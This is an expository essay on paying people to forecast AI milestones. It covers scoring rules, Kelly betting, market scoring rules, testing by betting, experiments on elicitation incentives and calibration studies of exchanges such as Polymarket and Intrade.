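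Being scored on a forecast can be equivalent to betting on it. Suppose a sponsor fines the researcher her Brier score in dollars. If she raises her report from 10% to 20%, her fine falls by 17 cents if the event happens and rises by 3 cents if it doesn't. Buying a fifth of a YES contract at 15 cents on the dollar would give her the same result. Raising her report further is like buying more at a rising price, and she should stop when the price reaches her own probability. The statistician Leonard Savage described this equivalence in 1971 and also showed that proper scoring rules correspond to convex curves, a result that Gneiting and Raftery later made rigorous. The curve gives an honest forecaster's expected score at each probability. Choosing a report means choosing a tangent to the curve, and because the curve bends upwards, every tangent lies below it except where they touch.

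Paying the researcher according to her score is a kind of bet, so it has some of the same weaknesses. If a dollar is worth less to her in a world with AGI, the payment will distort the probability she reports, just as a wager would.

### Staking money in proportion to belief

The log score corresponds to betting for the fastest long-run growth of wealth. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler whose private wire brings him baseball results while he can still bet at the original odds. If the wire never errs and he bets at even money, he should stake everything and double his money each time. If the wire is right only 80% of the time, staking everything still maximises his average winnings, but the first wrong message will ruin him. Kelly therefore maximised the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. The gambler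 then stakes 60% of his money each time, and his wealth grows by about 21% per bet in the long run.

For a yes/no event without fees, Kelly's rule is to divide all one's money between YES and NO in proportion to one's probabilities, whatever the prices are. The researcher would spend 20% of her money on YES and 80% on NO. This doesn't put all her money at risk, because a YES and a NO contract together always pay $1, so matched pairs amount to cash. If her probability is *q* and the price of YES is π, settlement multiplies her wealth by *q*/π if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − π) if it doesn't. In both cases, this is the probability she gave to the outcome divided by the outcome's price.

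Suppose she and the colleague who gives the milestone 60% have $1,000 each and bet with one another. Their bets match at a price of 40 cents. If the milestone happens, she ends with $500 and he ends with $1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3, the same as 20% to 60%. If it doesn't, she ends with $1,333 and he ends with $667, a ratio of 2 to 1, the same as 80% to 40%. The price doesn't affect these ratios because both of them bet at the same price. Over a series of bets the ratios multiply, so if two people start with equal wealth, the base-2 logarithm of their final wealth ratio is the difference between their total log scores in bits, and someone who leads by 5 bits has 32 times as much money.

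Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, point out that this transfer of money follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If an onlooker starts with equal confidence in the researcher and her colleague, his confidence in her should be 25% after the milestone happens, the same as her share of their combined money. They also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors whose beliefs never changed. The price still closely followed the observed frequency of the event, because money moved to the traders with more accurate beliefs.

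Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if 100 traders start with equal wealth, the market price's total log score never falls more than 6.6 bits behind the best trader's, however many events they bet on. That shortfall is trivial when averaged over a thousand events, but over ten AI milestones it could be as much as two thirds of a bit per event. When only a few such contracts have settled, the market may not yet have moved much money to the people who understand AI.

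Many bettors stake only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer et al. show that this is equivalent to staking the full amount with a belief closer to the price. If the colleague believes 60% but stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount when the price is 30 cents, his money will grow or shrink as if he believed 37.5% and staked the full amount. We can therefore recover log scores from people's winnings only if we know what fraction of the Kelly amount they staked.

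### Paying for corrections when nobody else will trade

Kelly bettors still need someone to bet with. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, showed how a sponsor can take the other side at a limited cost. The sponsor posts an opening probability, and anyone can replace the current probability with their own. A trader who moves it from π₀ to π₁ receives

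*b* ln(π₁/π₀) if the event happens, or *b* ln((1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)) if it doesn't,

where *b* is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses, ln is the natural logarithm, and a negative result means the trader pays. This is her log score minus that of the person she replaced, multiplied by *b*. Since she can't affect the score she replaces, she does best by moving the probability to what she believes.

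Suppose *b* is $100 and the opening probability is 50%. The researcher moves it to 20%. She will gain $47 if the event doesn't happen and lose $91.63 if it does, so at her own probability of 20% she expects a profit of $19.27. She doesn't need another trader to take the other side. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* describes such a system as an automated market maker when trading is busy and a simple scoring rule when it is thin.

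The sponsor's cost depends only on the opening and closing probabilities, because each trader in effect pays off the previous one. If the question opens at 50%, the most the sponsor can lose is *b* ln 2, or $69.31 in this example, no matter how many people trade. A sponsor who opens at another probability can lose more. At 8%, the loss can reach about 2.5*b* if the event happens, but a sponsor who believes the 8% expects to lose at most 0.28*b*.

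This subsidy must be fairly large to make small errors worth correcting. With *b* at $100, a trader who moves the price from 8% to 16% and is right about the probability expects to gain only $3.45. To raise her expected gain to $100, the sponsor would need to set *b* at about $2,900 and risk losing about $2,010 on a question that opens at 50%.

The subsidy ensures that traders have someone to trade with, but it does not remove the cost of waiting. With the same *b*, a sceptic who wants to lower the price from 16% to 8% must put up about $2,010 for an expected gain of $82. If the question settles in five years and pays no interest, the same money would earn $555 elsewhere at 5% a year, so she still has no good reason to trade.

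### Betting against a forecaster

If a forecaster's probabilities are good, nobody should be able to get rich by betting against them. The statistician Glenn Shafer turned this idea into a test in *Testing by betting* (2021). The tester treats each stated probability as a price at which he can buy either side of a bet. He starts with $1 and never risks more than he has accumulated. Shafer thinks that turning $1 into $1,000 in a year or two by betting against a weather forecaster would be convincing evidence against the forecaster, and that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention.

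The betting score is the factor by which the tester multiplies his money. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, each bet has an expected gain of zero, so the tester finishes with $1 on average. His chance of finishing with $20 or more is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above $1. If the betting score is 20, either the forecaster's probabilities are wrong or an event with at most a 5% chance happened.

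Every such bet also implies a rival forecast. If the researcher says 20% and a tester splits his money 60 to 40 between YES and NO at her prices, he is betting like someone who believes 60%. His money triples if the event happens and halves if it doesn't. The betting score equals the likelihood ratio, which is the tester's probability for the actual outcome divided by the researcher's. Kelly betting produces the same ratio between two people's wealth.

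Shafer's test needs very little money, and he says play money would do. But the tester must declare each bet before the outcome, while the forecaster's probability still stands. A forecaster who never gambles can be tested if she publishes her probabilities.

The tester must also set a limit on his losses at the start. In his 2020 talk *Testing by Betting*, Shafer warned that people can appear successful by betting more when they are behind. Someone who bets on fair coin flips and doubles his stake after each loss will almost always finish $1 ahead. But if he was prepared to lose ten times in a row, he was risking $1,023 to win that dollar, and his betting score is 1.001. In *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (2024), Shafer adds that a tester who keeps to his original limit may decide as he goes whether to continue. This flexibility suits AI forecasting, where people keep thinking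 of new questions.

Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objects that there are endless possible betting scores and that researchers need a reason connected with their goals to choose one. This is a fair criticism of tests that don't compare a forecast with a particular rival. It is weaker when two forecasters have given probabilities for the same events, because a tester can use one forecaster's probabilities to place bets at prices set by the other's.

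A tester who loses money hasn't shown that the forecaster is right, because he may have bet on a poor rival forecast. Shafer's earlier draft, *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), recommends trying a rather different bet next time.

### How many events it takes

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated events 8%, another gives each of them 16%, and 16% is the true rate. (The two percentages come from a wager about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

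| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score at 8% | 0.8464 | 0.0064 | 0.1408 |
| Brier score at 16% | 0.7056 | 0.0256 | 0.1344 |
| Log-score gain of 16% over 8%, in bits | +1.000 | −0.131 | +0.050 |

Each time an event happens, the 16% forecaster doubles her money relative to her rival's, which is a gain of 1 bit. Each time one fails to happen, her relative wealth falls by about 9%, or 0.131 bits. Her average gain per event is

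0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits.

Evidence of 20 to 1 is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Dividing by the unrounded average gain of 0.0498 gives about 87 events.

Even 87 events may not be enough. If 14 of them happen, which is about the expected number, the evidence favours the better forecaster by 21 to 1. If only 10 happen, the evidence is slightly against her, and chance alone will produce 10 or fewer about one time in six. She would need roughly 260 events to have a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

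*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* offers a way to see this problem in advance. It defines a bet's "implied target" as the score a tester can hope for if his own probabilities are right, calculated from the expected logarithm of his wealth. If the tester gives a single event a probability of 16% and the forecaster he is testing gives it 8%, the implied target is 1.035. Even if the tester is right, he can hope to increase his money by only about 3.5%, so one such bet can hardly be a serious test of either of them.

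Larger disagreements need far fewer events. If one forecaster says 10%, another says 60%, and the true rate is 60%, about four unrelated events are enough on average for evidence of 20 to 1. The strength of the evidence depends on how far apart the forecasters are, so an outcome that surprises both can reveal very little about which one is better. In an example from the same draft, one hypothesis says that a measurement will average 0 and another says it will average 1, both with a standard deviation of 10. If the result is 30, the first hypothesis gave a result at least that high a chance of only about 1 in 740, but a tester who backed the second has multiplied his money by only 1.34. Similarly, a very surprising benchmark result may discredit everyone's forecasts without showing whose were better.

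AI milestones are also too closely related for this arithmetic to apply directly. Suppose one forecaster gives 8% and the other 16% to each of twenty milestones, and all twenty happen because they depended on a single breakthrough. Multiplying the twofold advantage twenty times gives odds of more than a million to one in favour of the 16% forecaster. But the twenty milestones were in effect one event, to which she gave twice the probability her rival did, so the evidence favours her by only 2 to 1.

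Shafer's rules prevent this mistake. A tester may multiply his scores only if each bet settles before he makes the next, at a price that takes the earlier result into account. If the twenty questions are all open at once, he has to divide his dollar among them. He puts 5 cents on each, doubles his money on all of them, and finishes with $2.

Forecasters could do better by saying how the milestones are related, for example by giving the probability of the second if the first happens. Hanson's logarithmic rule lets people trade on such combinations, and the sponsor's maximum expected cost is no higher than for separate questions. However, keeping the prices consistent may take an impractical amount of computing. Without such probabilities, the evidence builds up slowly. If AI research produced five unrelated milestones a year, it would take more than 17 years to reach 87.

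### Other ways to make a profit

With so few independent events, many profitable bettors will have been lucky. If 1,000 people with no special knowledge each bet $1 at fair odds on a different long shot that pays $20, about 50 will multiply their money by 20. A betting score of 20 is good evidence of skill if we picked the bettor in advance, but weak evidence if we found her by looking for the biggest winner. Lists of the most profitable traders on exchanges such as Kalshi have this problem.

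It also takes longer to tell luck from skill when people bet on likely outcomes. Suppose a sceptic pays 95 cents for NO on a series of unrelated milestones that each have an 8% chance of happening. He overpays by 3 cents on each bet, yet he has a 43% chance of winning all of his first ten. Conversely, people who buy YES on long shots may lose for years even when their contracts are underpriced.

Bettors can also choose which bets to talk about. Shafer gives the example of a scientist who tests twenty factors and finds one result that is significant at the 5% level. In betting terms, she staked $1 on each test, lost nineteen times, and got $20 back once. Her stakes also total $20, so her betting score is 1. If someone mentions only the AI bet that paid 20 to 1, we need to know how many others he made.

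Some profits come from information that others didn't have. Kelly's gambler is an extreme case because he knows nothing about baseball and makes all his money from a private wire. Kelly suggested that the wire could stand for "the totality of inside information available to the investor". An employee who has seen an unreleased model's test results may give excellent probabilities for next month's benchmark contract and profit from them. Her profit is little evidence that her probability for AGI by 2040 is any good, because she has no such information about that question.

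A bettor may also win repeatedly because of one mistaken idea. Suppose he believes a new training method will make AI progress very fast, and he buys YES on fifteen milestones at 50 cents each. The method turns out to be useless, but companies spend far more on computing than anyone expected, and all fifteen milestones happen. If the bets had been unrelated, the chance of winning them all by luck would have been 1 in 32,768. But they all depended on whether progress would be fast, and he was right about that for the wrong reason. His next fifteen bets could all fail when the spending slows.

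Even a reliable profit may not support the bettor's stated probability. Suppose YES contracts that pay $1 on a series of milestones cost 10 cents each, the milestones' true rate is 16%, and an enthusiast believes it is 60%. If he buys one contract on each, he will make an average profit of 6 cents per contract, although the market's 10% was much closer to the truth than his 60%. The profit shows only that the true rate was above the price. If he had used Kelly's rule to size his bets based on his 60% belief, he would have lost about a third of his money per bet in the long run.

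## Experiments: do stakes and markets bring out better probabilities?

Scoring rules and markets bring out honest probabilities only if people respond to the rewards as the theory assumes. Economists and psychologists have tested whether they do in laboratories and forecasting tournaments. Their questions are mostly about urns of coloured balls, football and world politics, and have known answers or settle within months.

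### Showing people how honesty pays

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied the binarized scoring rule, a popular way to pay people in economics experiments for reporting probabilities honestly. The rule offers one fixed prize, and a person's report determines her chance of winning it. If she reports a probability of *q*, her chance of missing the prize equals her Brier score, which is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Risk aversion shouldn't distort her report, because with only one prize even a cautious person wants the best chance of winning it, and in theory she gets that by reporting what she believes.

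The experimenters knew what an honest report would be because they had told participants the answer. Students in a Pittsburgh laboratory learned the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn rather than a blue one (8 in 10, for example), and then had to report that chance. They did this for ten rounds, with a prize of $8. Everyone was told that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw on screen how each possible report would change their chances of winning. Another group of 60 had the same payment rule but didn't see these numbers.

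The students who saw the numbers gave a false report 41.5% of the time, against 21.7% for those who didn't. Few of these were small slips, since false reports in the first group missed by 17 percentage points on average. Of two further groups, one read a description of the rule without the numbers, and the other had the numbers and a calculator to help interpret them:

| What participants learned about the payment rule | False reports overall | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
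|---|---|---|
| Only that honesty gives the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| That, and a description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| That, the description, the numbers, and a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| That, the description and the numbers, but no calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

The extra false reports mostly leaned towards 50%, and the payment schedule explains why. If the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins the prize 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% gives 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. The participant gives up one percentage point overall, worth 8 cents, but gains 15 points if the urn is blue. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance either way, and some students wrote afterwards that they chose it for that reason. Another group began without the numbers but learned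 after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The experimenters paid every group by the same rule, so the result is evidence against explaining the payment in detail, not against paying. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people gave better reports when they had an incentive to be accurate.

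A similar distortion appeared in a second experiment, where people had to form an opinion of their own instead of repeating a number they had just heard. In it, 142 students estimated their chances of having come first in a group of four at adding numbers. Without the payment schedule, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the schedule, the difference was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so anyone who saw only that result would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

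The problem also occurs under other payment rules. When Danz and colleagues paid people by the ordinary quadratic rule, 39.2% of reports were false when people saw the numbers and 25.6% when they didn't. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) reports the same pattern for the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, another standard way of paying for honest answers, and attributes it to misunderstanding. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. The participants in these experiments are mostly students playing for small sums, and experienced forecasters may well do better. Still, if a forecaster thinks an AI milestone is very unlikely, seeing the schedule of rewards could tempt her to report too high a probability.

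As one remedy, Danz and colleagues suggest asking a cruder question with a larger reward for a correct answer, such as whether a person's probability is above or below 30%. Offering a bet at fixed odds is one way to ask such a question. Suppose someone believes an event is 80% likely and can buy a contract for $5.60 that pays $8 if the event happens, a price of 70%. Declining would lose her an expected 80 cents, while reporting 70% instead of 80% under the binarized rule would lose her only 8 cents. The bet gives her ten times as much reason to act on her belief, but if she buys, an onlooker learns only that her probability is above 70%.

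### Markets against scored polls

The largest randomised comparison of markets and polls comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Five university groups competed on 500 questions, such as which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola by a given date (Penn Today, *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*). Within the winning group, Atanasov, Rescober, Stone and colleagues (2017, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to a "prediction poll", where they stated probabilities alone or in teams. The comparison covered 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed to rank highly on earnings, and poll forecasters to rank highly on Brier score.

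Whether the market or the polls were more accurate depended on how the researchers combined the poll answers. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polled probabilities. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers combined the teams' forecasts statistically, giving less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, and recalibrating the result.

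Averaging forecasts can give a probability that is too close to 50%, which recalibration corrects. Suppose four forecasters each know a different fact that favours a milestone, and each therefore says 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all four facts would be more confident. A statistician might correct for this by squaring the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. In a market, a trader who sees that the price is too low can make a similar correction by buying.

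The statistician needs settled questions to work out whose forecasts deserve more weight and how far to push the average toward 0 or 1. A geopolitical tournament provides hundreds of them, but AI milestones settle more slowly, and a forecaster's record on elections or epidemics may not carry over to AI. Without a relevant record, a poll of AI forecasters may have to rely on something close to the simple average, which was less accurate than the market. But Atanasov and colleagues found that the polls' biggest advantage came at the beginning of long-running questions, and questions about AGI can stay open for many years.

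In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), traders in the same tournament also had to state how likely they thought an event was each time they placed an order. Combining these stated probabilities with the market price gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the price alone, so the traders had information that the price didn't fully reflect. This is plausible even in a well-run market, because a trader who believes 60% and one who believes 90% may place the same order when the price is 50 cents. The result supports Manski's proposal to ask people for their probabilities directly, which an exchange could do while still offering trading.

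The choice of forecasters may matter more than the choice between a market and a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared the two methods using large ordinary crowds and small groups picked for their past accuracy. The small groups did better than the large crowds, while markets and team polls were statistically tied. The 2017 comparison left out the tournament's "superforecasters", who ranked in the top 2% of thousands of participants.

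Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has since compared them with real-money prices on Polymarket. The comparison, *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, covers interest-rate decisions by four central banks, with 1,756 daily forecasts from each side. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159, and scored better on 76% of days. This is weaker evidence than the tournament provides, because the company has a commercial interest in the result and nobody assigned forecasters to the two sides at random. The 1,756 days also provide far fewer than 1,756 independent tests, since a forecaster who is right about a meeting on Monday will usually be right about it on Tuesday too.

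### Real money against play money

The tournament compared a market with a poll, but it didn't test whether traders do better when they can lose their own money. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) examined that question by comparing prices for the same 208 National Football League games on two online exchanges, TradeSports, an Irish site that took real money, and NewsFutures, an American site that gave its members play money. The games took place over fourteen weeks in 2003, and the comparison used the last trade before noon on the day of each game.

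The comparison was matched but not randomised. Traders had chosen their own website, so the two crowds may have differed in skill as well as in what they had at stake. The play money also had some value, because each month the richest members could use it to bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The lead author worked for NewsFutures.

The two exchanges were almost equally accurate. On average, TradeSports prices implied a 43.9% chance of winning for the team that lost, and NewsFutures prices implied 43.6%. Their average log scores were identical to three decimal places. The economist Christoph Siemroth notes that the two sets of prices would have finished 6th and 8th out of almost 2,000 entries in a contest where people stated probabilities for the same games.

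Each price still contained some information that the other lacked. Buying a team on TradeSports whenever its NewsFutures price was higher, and selling whenever it was lower, would have returned 4.8%. Trading on NewsFutures by the same rule, using TradeSports prices as the guide, would have returned 8.0%. Both figures ignore fees and assume that someone would have taken the other side of each trade. A regression of results on the two prices gave them nearly equal weight, which the paper presents as a sign of equal accuracy. But the standard errors on those weights were larger than the weights themselves, so the regression could hardly have detected even a sizable difference in accuracy between the exchanges.

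Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects of real money may have cancelled out. It gives traders more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting, such as an inheritance. On a play-money exchange, the main way to get rich is to predict well. Some NewsFutures members had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

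If this explanation is right, football is a poor guide to AI. Newspapers and broadcasters cover every team in detail, so traders need little research of their own. Real money should help more when useful information is hard to find. Consistent with this, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets* that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on events outside sport. Someone forecasting an AI milestone may have to read technical papers, study a benchmark's rules and estimate how much computing power a laboratory can afford. Few people will do all that for play money, but a real-money market with little trading won't reward the work either.

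### Simulated traders and a two-year wait

None of these experiments made people wait years for their winnings. A trial that did would take years, and when Maresca wrote in February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket had begun paying interest too recently for any contract much longer than a year and a half to have earned interest from start to settlement. Maresca therefore ran 400 markets with the simulated traders described earlier, 100 for each combination of wait (four days or two years) and interest (paid or not). The traders could earn 8% safely over two years, or an expected 20% by taking a risk.

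Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average gap between the final price and the true probability. Interest cut this added error by about 83%, to 0.12 points. It had a much larger effect on participation in the two-year markets, raising the share of wealth in contracts from 16.9% to 61.6%. Interest also raised trading volume above that of the four-day markets, although the gap between bids and asks remained wider than in those markets.

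The simulation is good evidence that lock-up cost can work as the theory describes. The experimenter set the true probability and gave traders equally good information whether the wait was short or long, which no real exchange can do. Traders also had to state a probability in every round, so the price could be compared with their own estimates. In two-year markets without interest, they left the final price 2.3 percentage points from their average belief, compared with 1.6 points in the four-day markets.

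The size of the effect is less certain, even for simulated traders. Maresca measured prices by the last trade. When prices were measured by the midpoint between the bid and the ask instead, the long wait added only 0.40 points to the final error, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.112), and interest no longer improved accuracy significantly. The long wait still increased the average error over all ten rounds by a small but statistically significant amount.

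The simulation also can't show how much accuracy people would sacrifice for a better return elsewhere. The software reminded the traders in every round what they could earn outside the market, but a person browsing an exchange on her phone may not think about that at all. Pilot versions included cautious traders, but they hardly traded, and Maresca left them out. On a real exchange, many of the sceptics whose money would bring an inflated price down may be cautious. Running the same model 400 times gives a precise estimate of how that model behaves under those instructions, but it doesn't sample the variety of human traders. Maresca acknowledges that other researchers have found markets of language models less prone to bubbles than markets of people.

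The increase in participation may also make prices harder to manipulate. Maresca cites Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025), who found that attempts to manipulate prediction markets can affect prices for a long time, especially when trading is thin. If interest draws people into a long-dated AI market, it could help protect the price from such attempts, even where it does little for everyday accuracy.

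### Paying for agreement when no outcome will come

Interest doesn't help if nobody will ever settle the question, or if it will be settled only after the forecasters die. For example, nobody can settle how much a particular safety law would reduce the chance of an AI disaster by 2100, because nobody will observe the same century both with and without the law.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad, Mellers and colleagues proposed paying forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Forecasters are split into two groups, and each person tries to match the median forecast of the other group. If forecasters expect the other group to study the evidence carefully, the obvious way to predict its median is to do the same.

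Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that later resolved, so they could compare its forecasts with the outcomes. People rewarded for matching others' forecasts were about as accurate as people rewarded under a proper scoring rule. The researchers also used the method to estimate how many COVID-19 deaths different policies would prevent, a question that later death counts could not fully answer.

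The researcher is still paid for predicting opinion, however. Suppose her penalty is (*r* − *m*)², where *r* is her report and *m* is the other group's median. She minimises her expected penalty by reporting the value she expects *m* to have. If her own probability is 20% but she expects a median of 30%, she should report 30%. She is even rewarded for leaving out good evidence that she thinks the others haven't seen.

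Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, deal with this by letting traders see the earlier forecasts before giving their own. Traders forecast one at a time, and the market may close at random after each forecast. The mechanism pays all but the last few traders according to how well their forecasts match the final one, which comes from someone who has seen all the earlier forecasts.

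The payment resembles Hanson's logarithmic rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome. If that forecast is *f*, a trader who moves the probability from π₀ to π₁ receives

*b*[*f* ln(π₁/π₀) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀))].

Suppose *b* is $100 and the researcher moves the probability from 50% to 20%. If the final forecast is also 20%, she earns $19.27, the same profit she would have expected from a market that settled on the event. If later traders return the probability to 50%, she loses $22.31.

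Honest reporting can be the researcher's best strategy here if she is rational and expects the last trader to know everything she knows and more, and to report honestly. If she believes 20%, then 20% is also her average expectation of that trader's forecast. The forecast may turn out higher or lower, but if she expected it to differ from hers on average, she would already have changed her mind. Her report also influences later traders, which could tempt her to mislead them, so the argument requires them to bring enough information of their own.

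Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, so nobody can gain by misreporting if everyone else is honest. The proof doesn't establish whether people would be honest in practice. The binarized scoring rule also had a sound proof, but students departed from honest reporting once they saw the payments.

Even with honest traders, agreement is a weaker check on forecasts than an outcome because it can't expose a mistake that everyone shares. If every forecaster relies on the same flawed model of AI progress, their forecasts will match closely and they will all collect their rewards. If they were paid according to the outcome, they would lose money when the event turned out the other way. A forecaster's best answer also depends on whose agreement is rewarded. If a panel of machine-learning researchers has a median of 40% for some milestone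 by 2060 and a panel of experienced geopolitical forecasters has a median of 5%, she should give very different numbers depending on which panel determines her pay.

Such a reward still gives her number a form of operational meaning, since anyone can look up what the panel said, but it ties the number to the panel's opinion rather than to the milestone. An organiser could strengthen the connection to the milestone by choosing panel members who forecast well on AI questions that have already settled, though a good record of predicting benchmarks a year ahead is limited evidence of skill at forecasting 2060.

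## The records of traded markets: accuracy, waiting time and profit

Traders on an exchange eventually see what happened, whereas a panel of forecasters can share a mistake and never find out. Exchanges have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts on elections, sport, wars and cryptocurrency prices, and we can use their records to compare what people paid with what the contracts turned out to be worth.

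### Checking prices against outcomes

A calibration study groups contracts by the price at which they traded and counts how many in each group paid out. If prices are good probabilities, about 20% of the contracts that traded at 20 cents should pay out. If there is a favourite–longshot bias, cheap contracts pay out less often than their price implies and expensive ones more often.

Contracts on the same event, or on related AI milestones, are not independent evidence. Suppose 100 contracts trade at 20 cents and 30 of them pay. If they concern 100 unrelated events and the prices were right, chance would produce 30 or more payouts only about one time in 90, so the prices were probably too low. But if they concern ten unrelated events, each with ten contracts that pay or fail together, then three of the ten events happened, and chance would produce three or more about one time in three.

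Contracts on the same event with different deadlines are an extreme case. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes 25 Polymarket contracts on whether the United States would strike Iran by various dates, all still trading a week before the strike of 28 February 2026. Eighteen settled YES, and the seven with deadlines before the strike settled NO. The date of the strike decided all 25, so it would be a mistake to count them as 25 separate results.

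Page and Clemen dealt with this problem in their study of Intrade, an online exchange, by grouping markets whose outcomes depended on one another. This sorted 1,787 markets into 597 "competitions". For example, they put every contract tied to George W. Bush's re-election in 2004, including those on individual states, into one competition. They then drew ten trades from each competition, so that a presidential race with tens of thousands of trades counted no more than an Academy Award. To find their margin of error, they resampled whole competitions rather than single trades.

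The choice of grouping can even reverse a result. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, took 561 million purchases on Polymarket and worked out what those below 10 cents would have returned if the buyers had held them to settlement:

| What the average weights equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% |
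| Every contract | −6.3% |
| Every event | +4.1% |

All three rows cover the same purchases. The last two rows differ because long shots did worse in events that listed many contracts. If one event has nine long shots that lose 10% on average and another has a single long shot that gains 20%, the average over contracts is −7% and the average over events is +5%. The first row's result is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

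Exchanges prefer a simpler measure. In March 2025 Polymarket claimed 90.4% accuracy a month before settlement, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. But Fan and colleagues found that 74% of its settled yes/no markets ended in NO, so always predicting NO would have scored 74%. They also looked at 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, and found that only 56% were priced at 50 cents or more one day before the first news report. For 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions, prices favored the right outcome every time.

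The 56% doesn't prove that the prices were wrong. If the chance of an attack is 30% on the day before, a price of 30 cents is correct, even though it will be on the wrong side of 50 cents whenever an attack comes. The comparison shows how much easier it is to forecast a scheduled announcement. A laboratory that reveals a new AI system without warning is more like the attacks than the rate decisions.

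### Prices far from the deadline

Page and Clemen's data cover 512,612 trades in markets that were mostly open for months. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near settlement but clearly biased far from it. Overall, contracts at 20 cents paid 15.3% of the time and contracts at 80 cents paid 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before settlement than it was later.

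This is the drift towards 50 cents that Antweiler's account of lock-up cost predicts. Page and Clemen also tested whether anyone could have profited from it. They used the earlier half of their markets to choose a trading rule, which was to buy contracts priced above 50 cents and sell those priced below, and applied it to the later half. It returned 9.55% on average. But the profit disappeared for a trader who needed 25% a year on her money, so she had no reason to correct the prices. A trader content with 5% apparently did have a reason, yet the errors remained.

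Waiting can't be the whole explanation. Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, yet the bias persisted. Page and Clemen suggest that good traders wanted far more than bank interest, because someone who makes 2% on each trade can earn over 10% by using the same money five times. With savings accounts paying 5%, nobody interested only in profit should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract that settles in a year, but Page and Clemen observed people doing so. Some may have been gambling for fun, and others may have wanted to impress onlookers with a high price. Page and Clemen also accept that people may judge probabilities better as more information arrives.

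Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, tried to measure the cost of waiting directly. In their model,

price = probability × discount,

where the discount is the value today of a dollar that arrives at settlement. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the NO side traded at around $0.96. Taken at face value, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming. But a trader who put $1,000 into NO would have earned only about $42, or 4.2%, after tying up her money for most of the year. She could have been completely certain of winning and still have refused to pay more.

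Contracts like this make it possible to estimate the discount, because when the probability is almost 1, the price depends almost entirely on the discount. Gebele and Matthes selected markets in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. For each length of time to settlement, they looked at the highest prices, assuming traders had the least doubt about those contracts, and attributed the remaining gap below $1 to the wait. Depending on how close to the highest price a contract had to be to count, traders seemed to require an average return of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year. Any remaining doubt about the outcome would make these estimates too high.

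They then checked whether the discount could explain the bias in prices far from settlement. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, the average payout exceeded the price, and the gap grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days to settlement, a rate they call the horizon gradient. Dividing each price by the estimated discount reduced the gradient to 0.9 cents with the smallest discount and 0.2 cents with the largest, a cut of 48% to 88%. The cut was slightly larger when they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to another.

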